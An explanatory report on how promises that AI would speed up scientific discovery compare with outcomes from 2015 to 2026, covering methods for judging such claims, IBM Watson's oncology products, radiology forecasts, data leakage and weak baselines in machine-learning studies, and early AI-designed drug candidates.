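# Promises that AI would accelerate scientific discovery, and what came of them, 2015 to 2026

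## How to compare a promise about scientific AI with its outcome

Manyika (2026), in *Introductory Notes*, traces the use of artificial intelligence in science back to programs such as DENDRAL, begun in 1965, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Ambitions have grown much larger since about 2015. Companies, laboratories and governments have promised that AI would speed up the discovery of drugs, materials and mathematical proofs, and some heads of AI companies now expect decades of progress in biology within a few years.

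Results so far vary widely. Biologists everywhere use AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. More than 3.3 million scientists have worked with its predictions, according to Manyika, who leads research teams in the field. No drug discovered with AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by late 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. These facts bear on different promises because one counts users and the other counts finished medicines, yet people cite both as verdicts on AI in science.

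### What a promise commits its maker to

Promises about scientific AI come in four kinds. The first is that a tool performs a task, such as predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. To check this, someone compares the tool with the baseline, the method people already use, on cases the tool has not seen. The second is that a system has made a discovery, and someone then has to establish that the finding is both true and new. The third is that AI speeds up a whole field. This is much harder to check because it requires a measure of the field's output and an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The fourth is a forecast, which names an event and a date.

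*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) quotes several promises of speed. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI would pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that designing a drug takes years and that "we can maybe reduce that from years to maybe months." The three economists think it reasonable to discount such statements somewhat, since optimism helps these companies raise money. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives two dated forecasts from OpenAI: an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028.

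In practice, one kind of promise turns into another when someone has evidence for a weaker claim but asserts a stronger one. Li (2026) calls this "claim drift" in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, and recommends writing next to each claim the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. For instance, if a robotic laboratory makes the compounds on its target list, its owners may say that it made them under the stated criteria, but not yet that the compounds are new to science or ready for use. This is a framework and not a finding, but it is useful for reading press releases.

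### Four levels of outcome

The sections on particular fields score their cases on four levels: technical result, adoption, verified discovery and downstream outcome.

A technical result means that the tool does the narrow task its makers described. Such a result can be impressive without advancing the science. Channing and Ghosh cite a model that predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy but had not learned Newton's law of gravity; the forces it inferred were wrong. They would not call an AI system successful in science if it only predicted well. That standard seems about right for promises of discovery but too strict for promises that were only about prediction.

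Adoption means that people outside the team that built a tool use it in their own work. Citations are a poor measure of this because many papers mention AI only as context. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 analysis of half a million papers, therefore looked for papers that actually used a large pretrained model. It reports nearly exponential growth in use, with the highest uptake in linguistics, computer science and engineering. Heavy use is good evidence that researchers find a tool worth their time, but weaker evidence about what they found with it. A count of users also gives the same weight to someone who looked up one protein as to someone whose whole project depends on the predictions.

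A verified discovery is a new finding that someone has confirmed by a method the field accepts: an experiment, an independent replication, a trial or a proof check. Both novelty and confirmation can be hard to establish. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a claim new to the model may already be in the literature, or may be missing from it because the claim is wrong. The paper also warns about systems that confirm their own findings because the same system proposes the idea, chooses the test, interprets the data and grades the answer. An outside check avoids this problem, but the appropriate check depends on the claim.

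Tests of discovery also differ in strength. Developers often show that their system can find a law or a molecule that scientists already know. This is some evidence of competence, but the answer may have been in the training data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts more weight on tests that give a system only what people knew before a certain date and ask it to predict later findings, although traces of these can still leak in. The strongest test uses an unsolved problem. Before anyone knows the result, the researchers write down the question, the system's set-up and the human contributions. Outsiders then check the answer.

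A downstream outcome is the result the promise was ultimately about, such as an approved drug or a material in use. Success at one of the four levels doesn't always depend on or lead to success at another. For example, thousands of laboratories can adopt a tool that has produced no discovery itself, and a system can produce a verified discovery that nobody outside its company ever gets to use.

### Verified findings and understood findings

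A finding can pass every check without people understanding why it holds. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish verification from understanding. A finding is verified once someone has checked its correctness by methods the scientific community accepts. It is understood once members of that community can also explain, defend and contest it.

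Their main example comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The check establishes that the formal statement follows, whether or not any human understands the argument. Mathematicians faced a milder version of this with the four-color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer search through more cases than any person could survey. Colleagues came to accept that proof partly because humans had designed its strategy, but an AI proof may lack a strategy that any human understands.

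How much it matters whether anyone can explain an AI-found result depends on the promise. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. A drug that passes its trials therefore fulfills a promise about treatment even if its mechanism is obscure. A promise that AI will help people understand nature also requires that people understand the result. Heidari and Mohseni propose that papers state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, which would at least let outsiders count how many can be explained.

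### Why faster steps need not mean faster science

Many reports of AI in research give a speed-up for one step. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides biomedical research into nine tasks and collects such figures for them. One system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, roughly 75 to 300 times as fast as human editors, who report needing 10 to 40 hours. Speed-ups in laboratory work were generally smaller. A robotic chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, or 1.7 times as fast, although some automated platforms reached 20 times or more.

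To get from a step to a whole project takes a formula known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 described how much a program gains from extra processors. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes to the step in question, and let *s* be the factor by which that step gets faster. Set the old total time at 1. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up of the whole, *S*, is the old time divided by the new:

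S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 30% of a project's work ten times as fast. The project then takes 0.70 + 0.03 = 0.73 of the old time, so the overall speedup *S* is 1/0.73 = 1.37. Even if that 30% took no time, *S* could not exceed 1/0.70 = 1.43, because the other 70% would still take as long as before. A step that limits the overall speedup in this way is called the bottleneck.

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Whole project, if that share goes 10 times as fast | If it goes 100 times as fast | If it takes no time |
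|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 30% | 1.37 times | 1.42 times | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 9.17 times | 10 times |

Skeptics rely heavily on this arithmetic. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a biomedical project, so even making those steps a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the time. The rest goes to steps that a language model does not speed up, such as the 12 to 18 months between a grant application and the award, the years needed to recruit patients, and the months needed to breed mice with the right genes. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that AI can address 30% of what holds back aviation, and calculates a maximum speedup of about 1.4 times.

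The formula is sound, but the inputs are weaker because neither author measured *p*; one supposed 5% and the other guessed 30%. As the table shows, the result depends almost entirely on *p*, which should also differ widely between fields. Mathematics, for example, doesn't require breeding mice, and if AI can take over 90% of the work on a proof, the maximum speedup is tenfold.

There are other reasons not to treat the ceiling as fixed. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the same formula to chip design, notes that AI agents may speed up several steps and that real work does not proceed one step at a time. If desk work and laboratory work each took half of a project's time, and AI made the desk work 100 times as fast and the laboratory work twice as fast, the whole project would go 3.9 times as fast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites John Gustafson's 1988 reply to Amdahl,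 which argued that people with more computing power take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, a laboratory might finish each project at the old pace but run more of them.

Perhaps the most important objection concerns quality. Agrawal and colleagues model the productivity of science as a product of four terms, one each for generating questions, ideas and designs, and one for testing. A tenfold gain in any term therefore raises productivity tenfold if the others hold steady. This need not contradict Amdahl's law, which counts the hours spent on a fixed list of steps. If AI picks better candidates, a laboratory runs fewer experiments that fail and spends less time on the slow step, even though no single experiment runs faster. For drugs, then, whether AI-designed molecules fail less often in patients matters more than how quickly AI designs them.

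Institutions can also speed up the slow steps directly. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform is the AI that designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Such changes take money and time. Hebenstreit and colleagues also consulted a small panel of eight senior biomedical researchers, all of whom named scientists' uptake of new tools as a critical bottleneck.

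### Judging forecasts

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. One miss therefore proves little, and it takes a good number of forecasts with stated probabilities to judge anyone. Most promises about scientific AI come with a "could" or a "maybe" and no number, so their makers' calibration is impossible to compute. (Li uses the same word for the fit between a claim and its evidence, which is a separate idea.)

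A reference class is the group of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate the chance of a new one. Human drug trials, for example, run in three phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for first signs of efficacy, and Phase III tests efficacy in large groups. By the FDA's rough figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, about 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25 to 30% of those pass the third. A drug entering trials therefore has a 6 or 7% chance of passing all three. A forecaster could object that AI-designed drugs form a class of their own. They have done better in Phase I, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026), though the advantage may not last into later trials. Even if every AI-designed drug passed Phase I and then did no better than other drugs, the chance would rise only to 8 to 10%. A narrower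 class fits the new case more closely but contains fewer past cases, and no rule determines how narrow it should be.

Famous cases are not a random sample, so counting them does not give a reliable success rate for promises about scientific AI. Li notes that the published reports of scientists working with OpenAI's GPT-5 are, by their own description, curated examples rather than a systematic sample. They show what can happen, but not how often it does. Well-known failures have the same limitation. A better method is to define a group in advance, such as all AI-designed drugs that entered trials in a given year, and follow every member of it.

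Promises that are not yet due cannot be scored either. Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib began Phase III in September 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI lists its main results for October 2029. Until then, the drug counts neither for nor against the promise. Because a drug can fail within months but takes many years to succeed, an early tally of finished cases will contain too many failures. Amodei's forecast is even harder to date, because its 5 to 10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists.

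A vague promise cannot be checked against its outcome, because no outcome could show it was false. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that anyone in 2035 should be able to command "the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025," as Agrawal and colleagues quote him. His prediction has a date but no criterion for judging whether it came true. The term "AI-discovered drug" is also vague, because there is no agreement on how much of the work AI must have done. The FDA is due to decide on the psoriasis pill zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The company that discovered the pill combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use." If the FDA approves the pill, some people will say that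 the promise of AI drugs has come true, and others will say that it was never an AI drug. Neither side can be shown wrong unless they agreed on a definition beforehand.

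## Medical AI from Watson to the pandemic, and the errors found in machine-learning studies

IBM's question-answering system Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Two years later, MD Anderson (2013), a cancer center in Houston, announced that it was using Watson "for its mission to eradicate cancer." The center's tool, the Oncology Expert Advisor, was meant to read a patient's records, compare them with the medical literature, suggest treatments and find suitable clinical trials, starting with leukemia. The center also expected the tool to help researchers "advance novel discoveries." IBM later sold two related products, Watson for Oncology and Watson for Drug Discovery.

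### Watson at MD Anderson

The Houston project cost $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017). The technology magazine CIO, citing a University of Texas audit, reported that almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. MD Anderson signed the contract in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. When IBM ended its support in September 2016, no doctor was using the system to treat patients. IBM and the university agreed that it was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use."

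The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and expressly gave no opinion on whether the software worked. Lynda Chin, who had led the project, called it "a success technically" in Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She had an interest in saying so, because the audit criticized her by name and she was married to the center's president. The tool never reached the clinic, so even a technical success would have fallen far short of what was promised.

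Chin described the obstacles in more detail to the medical news site STAT, whose 2017 investigation Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Medical records are full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal shorthand, and her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to read them. There were also too few patients. Watson needed data from many hospitals to find groups that respond differently to a treatment, and even 10,000 people with lung cancer was "still not a very big number," she said. In 2016 MD Anderson switched to a new electronic records system, and nobody updated the tool to work with it.

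### Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was a separate product, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. A couple of dozen doctors at the center decided what the software should recommend. Many buyers misunderstood how it worked, and a hospital in Florida told its patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation." The doctors went through types of patient one by one with IBM engineers and marked each treatment as recommended, an alternative or not recommended. The software did not learn from whether patients lived or died. It searched the medical literature, but only for studies to display next to the advice.

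So at best, the product could reproduce the preferences of one very good hospital. An IBM salesperson told STAT that it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care, but nothing in its training would have allowed it to do that.

Most of the published evidence came from concordance studies, which count how often the software and local doctors choose the same treatment. Agreement reached 96% for some cancers in some countries. At a Danish hospital it was about 33%, and the hospital decided not to buy the software. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. High agreement shows that the software can apply existing practice, while low agreement could mean that the software was wrong, that the doctors were wrong, or that Danish and American practice differ. IBM had run no clinical trial. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at the company, thought a trial unnecessary and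 said that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because a second opinion from software, unlike a parachute, has no obvious benefit.

The most favorable case was a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists. Its general doctors followed the software's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. It seems plausible that the advice helped them treat cancer better, but no published study measured whether it did.

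In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Norden had presented inside IBM a year earlier, which described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson (Advisory Board, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals*, 2018). In one example, the software suggested a drug for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against its use in patients with severe bleeding. According to the slides, the problem was the training. For each type of cancer, one or two doctors had trained the software on a small number of invented patients, so its advice reflected those doctors' habits.

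Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that the dangerous advice came up while IBM was testing the system and that no real patient received it. It also defended the use of invented cases, saying that old records show outdated treatments. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, also wrote that no patients were harmed. The slides are therefore much stronger evidence of how IBM built and sold the product than of injury to patients.

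Reported adoption continued to grow. STAT counted more than 50 hospitals with agreements in 2017. In 2018 IBM reported 230 hospitals and more than 84,000 patients, though this included its genomics products. On the four levels of outcome, Watson for Oncology had a limited technical result and real adoption, but no verified discovery and no evidence that patients lived longer.

### Watson for Drug Discovery and the sale

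IBM launched Watson for Drug Discovery in 2016. The software searched 25 million abstracts, more than a million full articles and 4 million patents for links between genes, drugs and diseases. Pfizer (2016), one of the first customers, hoped it would help bring new cancer drugs that act on the immune system "to patients more quickly." The average researcher reads only 200 to 300 articles a year, according to the two companies, but reading is only one early step in making a drug.

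In April 2019 IBM stopped developing and selling the product because of poor financial results, according to a STAT report summarized in KFF Health News' *Ups And Downs Of Artificial Intelligence*. But in The Register's *IBM Watson Health cuts back Drug Discovery 'artificial intelligence' after lackluster sales* (2019), an IBM spokesman said the company was not discontinuing the product and would keep supporting existing clients while it moved resources to software for clinical trials.

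In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022), which did not disclose the terms. Ridley, in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, gives a reported price of more than $1 billion and notes that IBM kept the core Watson technology. Most of the price was for products other than the cancer tools, such as databases of insurance claims and drug information and software for medical images, so it can't be used to determine what the cancer tools were worth.

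### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, made the best-known forecast about medical AI at a conference in Toronto in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Inside Story quotes him as adding that "it might be ten years." The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. Gans also distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training, and the two need to be judged separately.

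Hinton's advice was bad. American residency programs offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, up 4% in a year, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarizes an article by the researcher Deena Mousa. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 that year, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Official projections show the number of radiologist jobs growing 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

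He was closer to the truth about images. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. But such models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data.

Much better evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read the X-rays, as usual. In the other, radiologists worked with an AI system that rated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas, and usually only one radiologist read the low-risk images. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms.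 Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results showed that radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do.

This is a verified improvement in care, which is rare in medical AI. It does not show that AI alone outperforms radiologists, because radiologists made the decisions in both groups. It also helps explain why radiologists' jobs survived. By Mousa's figures, radiologists spend only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI made that part instantaneous, the same staff could do at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as much work, by Amdahl's law. Demand for scans has also been growing, partly because the population is aging.

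### Prediction models for COVID-19

When the pandemic began in 2020, researchers around the world built models to detect COVID-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Two large reviews of these models were both highly critical.

Laure Wynants and colleagues kept a running review in the medical journal *BMJ*. An early 2021 version covered 232 models and found only two promising enough to test further. One of these, the 4C Mortality Score, is a points score that a doctor can add up at the bedside. The final version concentrated on models that predict people's outcomes and assessed 606, counting new tests of older models. It rated 29 at low risk of bias, 32 as unclear and 545 at high risk. The sample was too small in two thirds of cases, and the researchers had evaluated the model's performance badly or incompletely in more than half.

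Michael Roberts and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) reviewed only studies that applied machine learning to chest X-rays and CT scans. Their search returned 2,212 studies, of which 415 were relevant, and 62 of those met a minimum standard of quality. None of the models in the 62 studies was fit for clinical use.

Some of the faults were basic. Many teams used public image collections that contained scans from one another, so the same scan could appear twice under different names. One popular set of comparison images came from children aged one to five, while the COVID patients were mostly adults. A model could score well on these data by distinguishing children from adults. Testing the models on patients from another hospital would have exposed the problem, but few teams did this.

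These reviews are strong evidence that the research was poor, but weaker evidence about AI in particular. Wynants and colleagues included many models that used ordinary statistics, and these often failed for the same reasons. Haste probably made the research worse, though similar errors appear in fields without that time pressure.

### Data leakage

The duplicated scans are an example of data leakage, in which a model is trained on information it would not have in real use. This inflates its test score.

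Suppose a team has two chest X-rays from each of 100 patients, half of them healthy and half ill. It puts 160 of the 200 images, chosen at random, into the training set and keeps 40 for the test. Now suppose the model learns nothing about the disease but can recognize a patient by the shape of the ribs. For any test image, the chance that the same patient's other image is in the training set is 160/199, or about 80%. In those cases the model matches the ribs, repeats the diagnosis it has stored and is right. In the other 20% it guesses and is right half the time. Its expected score is

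0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90

The team could report 90% accuracy for a model that would be right 50% of the time on new patients. Dividing the data by patient prevents this, because both images of a person then go into the same set, either training or test.

Leakage has other forms too. The input data for a model that predicts high blood pressure may include a list of the patient's medicines, with blood pressure pills among them. Or researchers may fill gaps in their data with averages computed from the training and test cases together.

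Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, became interested in the problem through political science. Several papers in that field reported predicting the outbreak of civil war with scores well over 90%, where guessing would score 50%. The high scores came from leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did little better than a decades-old standard statistical method.

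Narayanan and Kapoor's first survey found leakage in hundreds of papers from 17 fields. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* raised the count to about 650 papers in 30 fields. Most of the fields are medical, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect this is because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully. The count includes only errors that someone happened to find, so it doesn't give a rate for science as a whole. They think it is far too low, since researchers who check a field systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

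They also think researchers can avoid most of these errors once they know what to look for, and they wrote a 32-item checklist with 17 colleagues. Checking someone else's machine-learning study takes little work compared with repeating a psychology experiment if the data are available, but they often aren't. In one sample of 1,800 biomedical papers, researchers had promised to share their data on request, but 93% of them did not.

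### Weak baselines

A study without leakage can still mislead if it compares the new method with a poor alternative. Nick McGreivy ran into this problem as a doctoral student in plasma physics. He wanted to use AI to solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure and velocity change across space and time. Standard methods divide space into a grid and calculate the change at each point, step by step. They can be very slow, and dozens of papers reported that AI was faster, sometimes a million times faster.

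A speed comparison of this kind can go wrong in two ways. The researchers may compare AI with an old or inefficient standard method when a much faster one exists, or they may compare the two at different levels of accuracy. Suppose an AI solver takes 1 second and has an error of 1%, while a standard solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid and has an error of 0.01%. On a coarser grid, the standard solver might reach the same 1% error in 2 seconds. At equal accuracy, the AI would then be only twice as fast, rather than 100 times as fast.

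McGreivy and his adviser, Ammar Hakim, reviewed research on using AI to solve equations for fluids. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy reports that 60 of the 76 papers (79%) that claimed to outperform a standard method had used a weak baseline, including every paper with a large speedup. When he ran his own comparisons against the best standard methods, AI was at most slightly faster.

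The two also found that researchers seldom publish failures. McGreivy had seen this with physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that builds the equation into the network's training. It failed for him on equations slightly harder than those in the original paper, and a friend at another university had the same trouble, but neither published a paper about it. The original paper now has about 14,000 citations, and it took four years for anyone to publish a study of how the technique fails.

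Other specialists drew different conclusions from the review. Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google had independently reached similar findings, said it summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, co-founder of a company that sells AI simulations, argued that AI may do better on complicated industrial problems than on the simple cases in the review. He has a commercial interest, but he may be right, since the review did not test those problems. It does establish that most of the published speedups for fluid equations were overstated.

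McGreivy would like more contests like CASP, in which teams predict protein structures that other researchers have measured but not yet released. Such blind tests rule out most leakage and make it hard for teams to compare their own method only with weak ones.

### The retracted study of cancer microbes

In 2020 Poore and colleagues, in a group led by Rob Knight at the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Nature* that tumors carry distinctive mixtures of microbes. They had searched DNA and RNA sequences from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer for bacterial and viral fragments. Their machine-learning models distinguished one cancer from another with almost perfect accuracy, in some cases from blood alone. The result suggested that a blood test for cancer was possible, and members of the group had founded a company, Micronoma, to develop one.

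Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2023 and found two serious errors. Most of the sequences that the original group had counted as bacterial were human. Some of the bacterial genomes in its reference database contained stretches of human DNA by mistake, so the software often matched human DNA from tumors to bacteria, producing millions of false detections.

The other error explains the near-perfect scores. Before training, the group had adjusted the raw counts to remove differences between laboratories, and the adjustment gave each type of cancer its own pattern. For example, a virus that was absent from every sample would have raw counts of zero, but its adjusted value might be slightly higher for one cancer than for the rest. A model could then use that difference to identify the cancer. The effect is the same as leakage, because the adjustment added information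 about the cancer type to the data before training.

Knight's group defended its conclusions, and in a further analysis published in 2024 it said that signals specific to each cancer survived stricter cleaning of the data. *Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024. By then more than a dozen other studies had used the same data, and Gihawi and colleagues think those are probably invalid too. The retraction does not show that tumors contain no microbes. It came four years after publication, although the data were public and the problem was detectable from the start.

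### What retraction rates can show

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, looked for a broader pattern in a database of 227 million scholarly works. They used a language model to identify papers from their abstracts that applied AI as a research method. They then compared retractions per 1,000 papers, adjusting for language, publication type and period.

Papers that used AI had higher retraction rates in every field of the social sciences and humanities, and in every health field except veterinary science. In dentistry, for example, the rates were 0.92 per 1,000 papers with AI and 0.44 without. In the life sciences, AI papers had higher rates in 6 of 10 fields. In the physical sciences and engineering, they had the highest rate in only 4 of 17 fields. Castro-Torres and colleagues note that the gap is widest where researchers use AI tools without developing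 them. Inexperience with the methods would explain this, but their study does not test it.

Retraction rates don't show why papers were retracted. Journals retract papers for honest errors, as with the cancer microbe study, and also for fraud or doubts about integrity, like those that led MIT to disown a student's study of materials scientists. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023, mostly because of manipulated peer review and fake papers, and its journal *Computational Intelligence and Neuroscience* was among the worst affected. If sellers of fake papers favor AI as a topic, the retraction rate of AI papers will rise even if genuine researchers who use AI make no more mistakes than others.

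A low retraction rate also does not mean that a field is sound, because retractions depend on someone looking for errors and on a journal acting. Even in dentistry, fewer than one AI paper in 1,000 was retracted, and Narayanan and Kapoor write that faulty papers are "almost never retracted." Retraction counts also leave out milder remedies, such as the correction to the paper on A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory. A weak baseline is seldom grounds for any formal action, so a paper that reports a thousandfold speedup over an outdated method can stay in the literature and continue to be cited.

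## Drugs designed with AI, from the first company promises to the 2026 trials

IBM's Watson for Drug Discovery helped researchers search the literature. Several startups of the same period promised that their AI would go further and choose what a drug should act on, or design the molecule itself. In *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2025), Niazi dates the founding of Atomwise and Exscientia to 2012, BenevolentAI to 2013 and Insilico Medicine to 2014. Primack and Rychlewski report in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (2026) that investors have put more than $40 billion into such companies this decade, but few of their medicines have got beyond Phase II.

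### The stages of drug development and Eroom's law

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that binds to the target, then adjust it over many rounds until it is potent, reaches the right tissue and does not seem toxic. The compound then goes through animal tests, three phases of human trials and a regulator's review.

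In a standard model of drug development, a drug takes nine years to reach the market after chemists have settled on a molecule: 12 months for final preclinical work, 18, 30 and 30 months for the three phases of clinical trials, and 18 months from application to launch. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, a companion to an essay by Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, uses this model. Niazi estimates that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years and costs more than $2.6 billion per approved drug.

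In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold decline over 60 years. They called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backward. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell says the decline stopped around 2010 but has not reversed.

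Scannell and his colleagues gave four reasons for the fall in new drugs per dollar. New drugs have to beat a growing stock of good, cheap old ones. Regulators and the public tolerate less risk than they did in 1950. Companies got used to solving problems by spending more. And researchers overestimated how much new laboratory technology improves a drug's chances in people. The last reason matters most for AI, because DNA sequencing and the study of protein structures became vastly more efficient while drug output per dollar fell. Scannell asks why AI should raise output when those advances did not.

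### What the companies promised

In January 2020 Exscientia, a company in Oxford, and its Japanese partner Sumitomo announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, was entering Phase I. They presented it as the first AI-designed drug to reach human trials and said the exploratory research had taken less than 12 months, compared with the usual four and a half years. Exscientia's head, Andrew Hopkins, told the BBC that AI could create all new drugs by the end of the decade.

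By 2018, BenevolentAI said it could cut four years from early drug discovery. Recursion, a Salt Lake City company that uses AI to analyze photographs of cells treated with different compounds, had earlier set a goal of treating 100 genetic diseases by 2025. It had no approved drug by the end of that year.

Google DeepMind's parent company launched Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on AlphaFold. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads both DeepMind and Isomorphic, said he expected Isomorphic's first drug to be in trials by the end of the year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Dubach reports in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that the company hired a chief medical officer in June 2025, which suggests that it was seriously preparing for trials. A one-year delay is ordinary in the drug industry, but it matters more for a company that promises speed.

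Some promises were about drugs' success rates rather than speed. The data firm PitchBook predicted that AI would help "nearly double" those rates, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. More cautiously, Koller hoped in McKinsey's *'It will be a paradigm shift'* that by 2035 there would "maybe" be a lot more treatments.

### What became of the first candidates

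| Candidate and developer | What AI contributed | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia, Sumitomo) | Design of the molecule | Dropped after Phase I |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Choice of target | No benefit in Phase IIa, 2023 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | New use for a known compound | Little sign of benefit in Phase II; dropped in 2025 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | Choice of target | Dropped after an early trial |
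| Halicin (MIT) | New use for a known compound | Still preclinical in 2025 |
| Baricitinib (BenevolentAI, Eli Lilly) | New use for an approved drug | US approval for COVID-19 in 2022 |
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Choice of target and design of the molecule | In Phase III since September 2026 |
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, Schrödinger, Takeda) | Part of the design of the molecule | US decision due in March 2027 |

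DSP-1181 had a good safety profile in Phase I, but its developers dropped it. Niazi concludes that finding a drug faster does not guarantee that it will succeed in people. Exscientia also stopped work on a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type had little effect, according to the 2026 review *AI in Drug Discovery*. Recursion then absorbed the company in a merger worth $688 million.

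BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 was an ointment for eczema. Patients tolerated it, but it did no better than a placebo against itching or inflammation. The company later cut 30% of its staff. Recursion's REC-994 was for a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. It was also safe, but the trial produced little evidence that it worked, and Recursion's shares fell by more than 10%, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). Longer follow-up did not confirm early hints of benefit on brain scans. VRG50635, for the fatal nerve disease ALS, did not get beyond an early-stage trial, according to Bilodeau.

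These well-known cases can't provide a failure rate, but they show how such drugs tend to fail. The chemistry was good enough for patients to take the drugs safely, but the drugs did too little to treat the disease.

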